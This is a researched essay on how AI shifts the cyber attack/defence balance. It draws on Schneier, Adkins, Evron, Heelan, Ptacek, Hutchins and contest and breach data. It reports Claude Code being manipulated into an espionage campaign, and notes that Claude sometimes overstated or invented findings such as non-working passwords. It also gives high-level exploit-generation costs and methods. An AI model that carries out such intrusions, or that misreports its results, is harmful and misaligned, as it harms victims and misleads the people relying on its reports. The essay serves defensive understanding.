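# Bruce Schneier and other security practitioners on AI hacking and the balance between attack and defense

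## 2018 to 2024: why Schneier first expected AI to help defense

In computer security, the attack/defense balance is how hard and expensive it is to break into systems compared with protecting them. Attackers have usually had the advantage. Since 2018, the security technologist Bruce Schneier has written about whether artificial intelligence will change that. He expects AI to make the near future more dangerous but probably to favor defense later. Other practitioners disagree about how much AI changes for attackers.

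Schneier has written more than a dozen books, lectures on public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, and has testified before Congress. His newsletter and his blog, Schneier on Security, have over 250,000 readers, according to the blog's *About Bruce Schneier* page.

### The life of a vulnerability

All software contains bugs, which are programmers' mistakes. Schneier explained in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2018) that the reason is basically economic, because the market favors fast and cheap software over good software. Any large program therefore has hundreds or thousands of bugs. Most are harmless, but some, called vulnerabilities, let a person make the program do what its makers did not intend.

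Next, someone finds the flaw. A researcher will normally report it to the software's maker. An attacker will write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to break in or cause harm. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed is called a zero-day. The maker then releases a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Finally, users have to install the patch to be protected.

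Software flaws can go undiscovered and unrepaired for years. The Heartbleed bug was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before it was found and fixed in spring 2014. By then it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers to theft, according to DARPA (2016), the US Defense Department's research agency. A single flaw can also lead to a very large theft. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) recounts how Chinese military hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through a vulnerability in the web software package Apache Struts. They moved from a consumer complaint portal to other parts of the network, stole usernames and passwords, and over four months downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

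The usual case for the attacker's advantage follows from this cycle. A defender has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. In *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* (2017), Schneier attributed the advantage to the complexity of modern networks and the attacker's freedom to choose the time and method. Users also patch late. Verizon's 2026 breach report found that organizations had fully fixed just 26% of critical vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Vulnerabilities had also overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in, which Verizon's researchers attributed more to organizations falling behind on patches than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

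Not everyone thinks attackers have an inherent advantage. In a 2017 post, Schneier recommended an article by Rebecca Slayton, who argues that a cyberattack takes much more than a vulnerability and that the extra work offsets the attacker's advantage. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton adds that defenders have complete access to their own systems while attackers don't, and that failures of defense had until then been largely failures of management. If she is right, the balance depends a good deal on labor and organization, which automation could plausibly change.

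### The 2018 argument

Schneier (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, made his case in a two-page-or-so essay for the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computers are good at speed, scale and scope. People are good at judgment and at adapting to what they haven't seen before.
2. Defense lags behind attack because it leans on slow human work.
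3. AI will let computers take over human security work and do it faster and at scale.
4. So AI will help defense more than it helps attack.

The first premise is the least controversial. A computer can launch an attack in milliseconds, infect millions of machines, and scan code for known kinds of vulnerability. A person had to tell a real attack from a false alarm, understand the attack while it was happening, and respond. People are slow, get bored, and can keep only a few data points in their heads.

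Schneier listed four possible AI capabilities under the third premise, all of which he described as useful to both attackers and defenders. AI might discover new vulnerabilities, including new types, and then exploit or patch them automatically. It might react and adapt to an adversary's moves. It might also draw general lessons from single incidents and apply them elsewhere, and identify strategic and tactical trends in large datasets.

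Schneier called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defense "up to par with offense", which falls well short of predicting that defenders would win. He also warned that many of his details were likely to be wrong and that AI would probably introduce asymmetries nobody could foresee.

The second premise is flawed because attackers also depended on human work, especially scarce human skill. Schneier himself counted finding new kinds of vulnerabilities among the things that people did and computers could not. A criminal who lacked that skill in 2018 had to use tools that other people had written. If the same criminal has an AI that finds flaws and writes exploits, automation has relieved a skill shortage on the attacker's side.

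A decent reply is that attackers can spend months researching a flaw because they choose when to attack, while defenders have to analyze an attack as it happens. Defenders therefore gain more from replacing slow human work with computer speed. Schneier still reasoned this way in a February 2026 interview, which Rosenblatt (2026) published as *How AI can boost defenders*. He said that attackers already attack at computer speeds and that defenders will eventually match them.

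But the reply covers only speed. The scarcity of skilled people also limited how many could mount a serious attack, and AI can remove that limit however quickly defenders learn to respond. Schneier did not weigh the two effects against each other in 2018, and his conclusion doesn't follow without some estimate of their sizes. His later essays center on this point. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) warned that AI threatened to tip the balance completely toward attackers unless new kinds of AI-assisted defense arose. Schneier's July 2026 essay, *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, is about the loss of the skill barrier.

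### Danger first, defense later

Schneier had already made his current two-stage forecast by December 2018, at least for software vulnerabilities, in an essay about machine learning on Schneier on Security.

Schneier compared what happens when different people run the same vulnerability finder. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it. A defender who finds it can try to patch the system or block code that exploits it. A developer who finds it before the software is released can fix it before attackers can use it. Schneier thought this last use would win out. He said he would bet that in a decade or so, programming tools would remove vulnerabilities automatically and people would look back on the old days as "crazy years".

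"A dangerous ride" would come before that. People would first run the new tools on software already in use, which would give attackers hundreds or thousands of flaws to exploit. Many internet-connected devices have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them.

The same tool can hurt defenders at first and help them later as it improves. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that the defender misses, and can use those. That is 9 flaws with weak tools (*p* = 0.1), 25 at *p* = 0.5, 9 again at *p* = 0.9, and zero at *p* = 1.

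*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached a similar result for security spending in 2019. They found that a bit more investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and the defender when both invest a lot. Their reasoning relies on a fixed system having a finite number of vulnerabilities. The arithmetic above also assumes that defenders can repair whatever they find. On a device that nobody can patch, the attacker's supply of vulnerabilities is just 100 × *p*, and better tools only increase it. How long the dangerous period lasts therefore depends heavily on how much old, unpatchable software stays in use. Schneier did not estimate that amount.

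### What machines could do

When Schneier wrote these essays, the most striking demonstration of automated hacking was DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. It was an all-machine game of capture the flag, a hacking contest in which each team defends its own software while attacking everyone else's. Communications of the ACM reported that more than 100 teams applied and seven qualified. Their machines received programs that no one had analyzed before, searched them for vulnerabilities, proved each find by attacking an opponent, and patched their own copies. The scoring used availability as a multiplier, so a machine that took down its own service lost much of its score.

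Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036. Together, the seven machines wrote 421 new pieces of security software. One machine found a version of an old flaw in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had published papers on why automated tools kept missing that flaw.

Mayhem then entered the human tournament at DEF CON, the hacker convention held alongside the Challenge. Mike Walker, who ran the Challenge for DARPA, said beforehand that any finish but last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to the final scores from the organizers, LegitBS (2016). But it was only 1,321 points behind the team above it, and the organizers noted that it had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

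Walker hoped that automation might someday give defenders "a chance at a fair fight", and Schneier made a very similar argument two years later. The Challenge is weaker evidence for that hope than it might seem, because it showed that machines could both attack and patch, but not which skill would matter more outside the game. It also left out the slowest part of a vulnerability's life, when a patch exists but customers may not have installed it, because the machines installed their own patches.

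In his 2021 report, Schneier guessed that machines would routinely beat human teams in less than a decade. But in *AIs as Computer Hackers*, which IEEE Security & Privacy published in early 2022, he said he had no idea whether his prediction was on track. DARPA had not repeated its 2016 contest. China had held at least seven similar contests since 2017, and the People's Liberation Army increasingly hosted them. None of the 2016 finalists had used modern machine learning, but he presumed that most of the Chinese entrants did.

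In the same article, Schneier wrote that in 2018 he had predicted AI would benefit defense more, "at least in the short term". The 2018 essay has no such qualification, and both the December 2018 essay and the 2021 report treat the short term as the dangerous period. His recollection may just be a slip, but it reverses the order of his forecast.

### Hacking the tax code

*The Coming AI Hackers*, which Schneier wrote for the Belfer Center, defines a hack as anything that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. The definition applies to any system of rules, including those outside computing. The tax code, for example, takes financial information as input and produces an amount owed, and like software it has bugs. A drafting error in the 2017 US tax law left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. This was a bug but not a vulnerability,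 because nobody could use it to pay less tax. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability, because it let technology companies shift profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. By Schneier's definition, the accountants who used it were hackers.

Someone might feed an AI the world's tax laws and ask it for profitable loopholes. An AI might also hack a system by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. One owner rewarded a robot vacuum for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back. Schneier considered accidental hacks more dangerous because people might never notice them. He expected AI to hack financial systems first, since their rules suit computers, and thought ambiguity would protect most other human systems for a while.

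Schneier developed the idea in *A Hacker's Mind*, which was published in February 2023 according to the Belfer Center's page for Schneier (2023), although he called it his 2022 book in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026). In an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, he described using AI to find loopholes in laws before they take effect, the same remedy he described for software.

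Laws are much harder to patch than programs, though some fixes are quick. When the 2017 law capped deductions for property tax, people tried to prepay their 2018 bills, and the tax authority ruled most of that out before the year ended. More often, a fix needs new legislation, which can take years or never come. Schneier still thought defense would eventually prevail in both tax law and software, but he was more cautious about AI and security in general than he had been in 2018. Attacking AIs would work at computer speed, and he did not know whether defensive AIs could detect them and respond effectively, as his first essay had counted on them to do.

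## October 2025: the warning by Adkins, Evron and Schneier

On October 8, 2025, the trade publication CSO ran an essay that Schneier wrote with Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, and Gadi Evron, chief executive of the AI security company Knostic. In 2018 Schneier had listed things AI might do someday, but now the three wrote that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were already hacking computers.

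Adkins and Evron (2025) had published a warning without Schneier in late August, in a LinkedIn post titled *The AI Vulnerability Cataclysm is Coming*. They wrote that the cataclysm was "six months away, but hopefully longer", and that within six months AI could make exploitation fast enough to break cyber defense. They also wrote that attackers were already in "their AI singularity moment", while the defenders' moment had not begun. They didn't define the term, but they seem to have meant a point where one side improves faster than the other can respond.

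The post was more careful than its title. Adkins and Evron denied that it was a message of doom and conceded that older automated methods still beat many AI agents. One of these methods is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Their advice was mostly traditional: retire old software, limit what can run, and buy from vendors who can patch quickly. According to the commentary *AI at the Gates*, they also admitted that the six-month figure was arbitrary.

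### How the balance could tip

Adkins, Evron and Schneier noted that AI already automates parts of an attack, such as exploring a network and stealing passwords. They argued that AI has to outperform people in only one of four dimensions to be useful: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A program with mediocre skills, for example, is useful if it can attack a thousand companies at once. They expected AI to excel in all four eventually.

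That is true, but many tools help attackers without tipping any balance, so the argument depends on two further claims. The first is that AI reduces the skill, cost and time needed to find and exploit flaws, which helps average criminals most. Schneier had not weighed this skill barrier in 2018. The second is that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch once a flaw becomes public, or on its details staying secret. Adkins, Evron and Schneier concluded that, since attackers already had the advantage, these changes could "tip the scales completely".

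Making flaws easier to find also helps defenders, as Adkins, Evron and Schneier say later in the essay, so the argument depends on attackers gaining more. The most plausible reason they would is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere. If AI speeds up finding flaws but not patching them, attackers gain even when both sides have identical tools.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier overstated parts of their warning. They wrote that time to patch and the protection of secrecy were already gone. But the security company VulnCheck found that attackers used 28.3% of exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure, according to Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse*. That is alarming, but more than 70% took longer, and the figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited. The three also wrote that AI agents rival and sometimes surpass elite hackers, but a few paragraphs later they wrote that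 the most skilled people would probably keep an edge for now.

### Evidence from contests and laboratories

Most of the essay's examples involve no crime. The first is XBOW, a company whose AI looks for flaws in websites. In June 2025 it reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward.

According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, the country ranking counts points gained and includes only hackers who choose to take part. An accepted report earns 7 points, a large reward adds up to 50 more, and an invalid report subtracts 5, according to HackerOne's *Reputation*. A hacker who reports many moderate flaws can therefore outrank a more skilled one who finds a few severe flaws. XBOW's results fit the first description fairly well. Of the 885 findings that organizations on HackerOne had rated over 90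 days, 524 were of medium severity and 54 were critical.

Adkins and colleagues credited XBOW with over 1,000 new vulnerabilities, which is roughly the number of reports it submitted. In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW counted nearly 1,060 submissions. Organizations had resolved 130 of these, accepted another 303, marked 208 as duplicates of known flaws and 209 as merely informative, and had yet to decide on most of the rest. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before sending it. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's AI work, credited its success to checking each finding with ordinary software and warned against relying on a language model to confirm that a flaw exists.

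The second example is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the 2016 contest. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The essay describes the result as 54 new vulnerabilities found in a target system in four hours of compute, which is inaccurate in nearly every part.

The organizers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws, and the teams together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for those. Zhang, Park and colleagues later raised the count to 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, in *SoK* (2026). The competition had 53 separate challenges rather than one target system. The four-hour figure probably came from press coverage, since Cybersecurity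 Dive reported that each team got four hours of cloud computing time. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organizers' database, put the running time at about 143 hours.

DARPA's price of about $152 per task is, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the cost of one successful submission of any kind, which could be a patch or just a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent a total of $359,000. Dividing that by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, but the seven teams often found the same flaw, so one good system would cost less.

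Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which doesn't use AI, on the same challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credit language models' understanding of code for most of that gain. Reliability mattered even more for the final ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through.

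Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, is a better example because the flaws it found were real. Here too, the number given was a little higher than in the source. In August, Adkins and Evron wrote of "dozens" and cited a TechCrunch article whose headline gave 20, though Adkins works at Google and may have known of more.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) is the study that best supports the argument. It describes a system that reads the public notice of a flaw, installs the vulnerable version of the software, writes a working exploit and then writes a test to confirm it. Separate AI agents critique the work along the way. The system reproduced 428 of 841 published vulnerabilities, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. In a smaller trial, successful reproductions took about 18 minutes on average. An earlier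 team of 43 people needed 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 flaws by hand.

If an attacker can turn a public notice into an exploit within an hour for a few dollars, a monthly patching schedule looks very slow. But the researchers attacked copies they had installed themselves, with no defender watching, and every program had public source code. Their success rate ranged from 73% for flaws in software libraries, through 18% for desktop applications, to 8% (one of 13 flaws) for blockchain and financial technology projects. The work was also harder than Adkins and colleagues suggested. When the researchers gave the whole job to a single agent, it failed on all 15 flaws they tried.

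Secrecy helped, but less than defenders might hope. The full system could reliably reproduce the same 15 flaws, and it reproduced 9 of them when given only a short description. Across the 25 most common categories of flaw, it succeeded about 56% of the time when someone had published an example exploit and 43% when nobody had.

Automated success counts can also be too high. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a similar system with almost the same average cost, $2.79. When its developers independently replayed 51 of the system's claimed results, they reproduced the effect in only 36.

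### Evidence from real attacks

There are fewer criminal cases, but they matter more for a claim about attackers. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) that someone had used its model Claude to steal data and extort the victims. The attacker hit at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

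Adkins and colleagues wrote that the attacker automated the entire process. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, similarly said that Claude was executing the operation "end-to-end". He also said that one person with AI agents could now do what once took a team. His second statement describes the economics better, because a criminal was still in charge but had no colleagues to recruit or pay.

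The essay describes two other cases from that summer. Another Claude user created and sold ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Ukraine's cyber emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands during an attack. Together with the extortion case, these are good evidence that criminals and spies were using AI, but much weaker evidence of how often they did. Anthropic can see and ban only its own customers, not people running open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the maker's supervision. Villager, a hacking tool the essay also mentions, runs on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

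### Four phases of defense

The authors then sketched how defenders might use the same technology, in four overlapping phases.

In the first, AI makes vulnerability researchers more capable and lets many more people do the work. Adkins, Evron and Schneier compare it to IDA Pro, a tool that made it much easier to work out how a finished program functions. This helps defense only if the newly capable people report what they find, and if checking the AI's findings takes less effort than finding flaws the old way, which XBOW achieved with its automatic checks.

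The second phase is VulnOps, a term Adkins, Evron and Schneier introduced for vulnerability research as a routine business operation. They modeled it on DevOps, the practice of releasing and running software through one continuous, largely automated process. A company would search its systems all the time with tools that give repeatable results, instead of hiring experts for an occasional test. The tools would have to be cheap and reliable enough to leave running, which several of the contest systems were not. The company would also need people to fix what the tools find, because finding more flaws does little for an organization that already has a long queue of unpatched ones.

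In the third phase, finding and fixing flaws becomes part of producing software, so AI removes them before release. Schneier had bet on this in December 2018. Adkins, Evron and Schneier suggest that companies might start by testing products and buying only those that pass.

Automatic patching only works if the patches are correct, and in early 2026 many were not. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple AI agents the software flaws from the contest, along with proof of each one. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause, and others broke something else. Team Atlanta's contest system got 84% of its patches right, but two of its rivals got fewer than a third right. A company that installs such patches without review will sometimes replace a known flaw with one it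 doesn't know about.

The fourth phase, the self-healing network, is the most ambitious. Organizations would find and patch flaws in the software they run, including products bought from others, without waiting for the vendor. This would reduce the delay central to the authors' argument. It requires an AI that can safely change a program the organization didn't write and may not have the source code for. The contest didn't test that, since every program in it was open source.

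Adkins, Evron and Schneier themselves ask whether the patches would be correct and compatible, who would be liable, whether customers have a right to repair what they bought, and how customers' relationship with the vendor would change. If a hospital's AI patches its records system and the vendor's next update then fails, the vendor can reasonably say that it never sold or tested that version. In the February 2026 podcast interview that Rosenblatt published, Schneier said that vendors wouldn't like customers modifying a product every other day, and that the industry would have to rethink how it sells software and what owning it means.

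Adkins, Evron and Schneier close the essay by admitting that "these are all speculations". AI attacks might not develop as they feared, they wrote, and AI might give defenders abilities that nobody had anticipated. That description fits the four phases, but it fits the first half of the essay less well, because there they state as fact that defenders have lost the time they used to have.

### The following six months

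The most important new evidence came in November 2025 from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic said AI had done 80–90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, and called the campaign the first documented case of an AI agent breaking into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

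Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, before the CSO essay came out, so the campaign is better evidence for the essay's description of what AI could already do than for its prediction of what would come next.

Some practitioners doubted the 80–90% figure. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers were getting results from these models that nobody else could (reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*). Anthropic gave him some support by reporting that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

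The percentage is also hard to interpret. An AI that tries thousands of routine steps will do most of the work by almost any count, even if people choose the targets and make the few decisions that matter. The number of skilled hours the group saved per successful break-in would be more useful for understanding the economics of attacks, but Anthropic didn't publish that figure.

The six-month period in the LinkedIn post ended at the end of February 2026. Adkins and Evron never said what broken defense would look like, so their forecast is hard to judge. That month, Schneier told Google's interviewers to expect an arms race lasting several years. He said attackers would gain more at first because old code is vulnerable and they have no bureaucracy or procurement to slow them down. He had yet to see good defensive AI tools, he said, but he did not describe a collapse.

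## January to December 2026: practitioners dispute what cheaper exploits change

Adkins and colleagues warned in October 2025 that AI could turn rare hacking expertise into a commodity. In 2026, researchers put prices on some of that expertise, and practitioners disagreed about how many more attacks the low prices would cause.

### What an exploit costs

In January, the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. He had asked two AI models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to write exploits for a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. His own AI agent had found the flaw, and nobody had published an exploit for it. He set six scenarios with different goals and protections. Together the models wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

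Most solutions took less than an hour, and a full run on Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan was running at the same time.

Heelan concluded that a group's ability to break into networks may soon depend on how much AI computing it can buy rather than how many hackers it employs. He expected this first for tasks that an AI can attempt repeatedly without human help and that have a quick automatic test of success. Writing exploits is such a task, since an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the program and the exploit either works or doesn't. Moving through a victim's network is poorly suited to repeated attempts because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation, and Heelan said his experiment provided less information about that part. He suggested watching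 for companies that sell AI agents to run live computer systems, a job where a single mistake can also be irreversible. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated it.

His target was also easy. QuickJS has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is much less complex. The models got past its protections through known gaps, although human exploit developers usually do the same.

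In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it at first gave only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A researcher at the security company Hacktron used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack the copy of Chrome built into the chat application Discord. The model produced a working exploit after about a week. The AI fees were $2,283, and Hacktron valued the researcher's roughly 20 hours of work at $4,000, for a total of $6,283.

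That copy of Chrome was nine major versions out of date, and Google had already fixed the flaws that the exploit used. Discord's main window also lacked a layer of protection that most such applications have. Even so, 27 approaches failed before one worked, and the researcher had to choose the vulnerability and repeatedly redirect the model when it got stuck. An attacker would have needed another flaw to deliver the exploit to Discord's users. Hacktron expected small, capable teams to gain much more from AI than random amateurs would.

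Hacktron said the exploit was profitable even on the legal market, citing a $10,000 prize from Google and a $5,000 reward that Discord had once paid it. This is doubtful, because Google's prize is for exploits against the latest version of its software and Discord's reward is less than what the exploit cost. The illegal market may well pay more.

### When a cheaper exploit pays

An attacker who uses an exploit instead of selling it has other costs to cover. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used this sort of reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that an attack on a large number of people has to pay on average, so many attacks that are technically possible never happen. A simple version is:

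Profit = *N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*

Here *N* is the number of targets, *p* the chance of success against each, *V* the payoff from a success, *c* the cost of attacking each target, and *F* the fixed cost of getting the exploit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of earning $100,000 from each target, so *pV* is $5,000. Getting through the network, stealing the data and negotiating a ransom costs $4,000 per target, which leaves an expected $1,000 to cover the exploit. An exploit that costs $100,000 pays for itself after 100 targets, while one that costs $6,283, like Hacktron's, does so after seven. If the attacker can reach only 20 targets before the rest install the patch, only the cheaper exploit is profitable.

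But if each target costs $5,500 to attack, the attacker loses $500 on each one, even if the exploit is free. If automating the rest of the attack lowers that cost to $3,000, the attacker recovers the $100,000 spent on the exploit after 50 targets.

Heelan and Hacktron showed that AI can cut *F*. The steps that Heelan was less sure about belong to *c*.

### The end of scarce attention

Thomas and Erin Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 30, 2026) argues that a lower *F* changes a great deal. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, argued that a scarcity of expert attention had protected most software. The best exploit developers used to learn obscure details of how computers draw fonts because that knowledge let them break into browsers, which were valuable and prestigious targets. They rarely bothered with routers, databases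 or printers. A criminal could earn a ransom by breaking into one of those, but a reliable browser exploit was worth more.

Ptacek predicted that AI agents would soon do much, and perhaps most, of the important vulnerability research. His main evidence was the work of Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, whose team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. Carlini ran the model over a program one file at a time and then had it check its own reports, almost all of which held up. Ptacek reasoned that if any program can be searched this way, attackers will stop choosing their targets carefully and aim at everything. He worried more about equipment that someone has to drive to and patch by hand than about Chrome and phones, which have expert staff and update themselves.

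None of the veteran researchers he consulted disagreed about the direction. One expected layered defenses to keep exploits difficult even once flaws are easy to find. Another pointed out that experts never wrote down many of their techniques, so models might not be able to reproduce them.

In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho thought the first objection was right only for the most difficult exploits. Layered defenses do not protect against a flaw in a public website that gives direct access to the company's database. Jericho, who works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database, also doubted that AI would be reliable soon, and recalled a test in which ChatGPT invented every flaw it reported. That test was a couple of years old, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

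Jericho argued more convincingly that defenders will eventually run out of flaws to fix only if people don't keep adding new ones so quickly. Researchers had disclosed 265 vulnerabilities in a single AI package, OpenClaw, in 69 days.

Evron led a briefing in April 2026, *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, whose contributors included Schneier and Adkins. They called the attackers' gain structural.

### Better tools for defenders

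Louis Nyffenegger, the founder of PentesterLab, published a reply to Ptacek the next day (PentesterLab, 2026). He accepted that AI can find flaws in bulk but thought defenders would gain more. He argued that companies that sell exploits work in secret, often on networks with no internet connection, so they can't send their work to Claude or GPT and must use weaker open-weight models. A software maker, he said, can run the best available model on its own code.

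Nyffenegger also argued that a modern exploit is usually a chain of several flaws, and that fixing any one of them breaks the chain. Defenders can keep rewriting code that looks fragile until no chain works for long, without having to prove that any flaw is exploitable.

This argument works well for software makers with the staff to fix flaws and for attackers who need secrecy, but less well elsewhere. The extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 was using Claude, so at least some criminals have access to leading models. Jericho's website flaw could be exploited on its own, without a chain of other flaws. In Hacktron's experiment, Google had already fixed the flaws in the chain, but the exploit still worked because the old version of the browser was still in use.

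James Shank, director of threat operations at the security company Expel, reached Nyffenegger's conclusion for a different reason. In a May debate that Garrison (2026) published as *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development*, he argued, as Slayton had, from defenders' knowledge of their own systems. He thought AI would favor attackers only if defenders failed to act. He also admitted that defenders have to consider contracts, laws and liability when they adopt AI, which makes inaction more likely.

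### Attackers who already have a way in

Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in the same debate that cheaper exploits will change little for most criminals, because they can get people to hand over their passwords. He said that before AI, skilled developers could turn a patch into an exploit in about a day, and criminals still showed little interest. He expected more change among governments that had been unable to afford zero-days.

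In the model, a stolen password is a way in with *F* close to zero. A criminal who relies on passwords gains nothing when the cost of an exploit falls from $100,000 to $6,283, unless an exploit succeeds more often or reaches victims whom deception can't reach.

Joshua Saxe similarly argued in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that capabilities alone don't cause attacks. Convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes are now nearly free and need no special skill, yet Saxe thought fraud had increased much less than people had predicted. Using a new exploit against a real victim takes more skill than any of these, so he expected criminals to adopt new exploits slowly too.

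A reader replied that yearly losses in US internet crime data had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. That fivefold increase is large, but losses were already climbing before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The total also doesn't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't, so it can't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

Replying to Hutchins, Greg Notch, Expel's chief technology officer, agreed that today's criminals don't need exploits, but said that cheap ones would bring in less skilled people who couldn't previously attack this way. He added that attackers used exploits more before businesses moved to cloud services and passwords became the easier route. If exploits become cheap, or passwords become hard to steal, attackers can switch back to exploits.

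In September, Hutchins returned to the subject in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), on his MalwareTech site. He wrote that worms were spreading automatically years before modern AI, and that none of the defenses against very fast attacks require AI. A reply from flyingpenguin, *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, accepted his advice but objected to his use of figures from the security company CrowdStrike. Hutchins had trusted its finding that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to spread beyond the first computer but rejected its finding that AI-enabled attacks had risen 89%, though both came from the same press release (CrowdStrike, 2026). The complaint is fair, but timing an intruder is easier than judging whether the intruder used AI.

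### How intruders got in

Hutchins estimated from internal logs that about 99% of attacks began with stolen identities, phishing or similar tricks. Large surveys of successful break-ins attribute a much larger share to exploits than his estimate implies. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, compared with 16% for phishing and 13% for stolen credentials. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, also found exploits to be the most common way in, at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11% (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

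Part of the gap may come from what each source counts, since logs include attacks that failed. Verizon's figure for credentials also covers only the first step of a breach. Passwork, a vendor that summarized the full report, says attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches.

Still, Hutchins was wrong that criminals have no use for exploits. Verizon attributed a financial motive to 99% of health care breaches and espionage to only 2%, yet attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, more than through phishing. Criminals must have carried out most of those. This doesn't refute Saxe's version of the argument, because he had included known, unpatched flaws among the traditional methods he said were already enough.

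Verizon's survey covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Mandiant's covers incidents from 2025, so neither can measure the effects of exploit-writing in 2026. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

Verizon found that attackers used AI widely, but mostly for familiar techniques. The median attacker in its data had sought AI help with 15 known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware used techniques that were rare or absent in existing malware. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), some of Verizon's AI results came from Anthropic's investigations of its own users, so attackers who run open-weight models are probably underrepresented.

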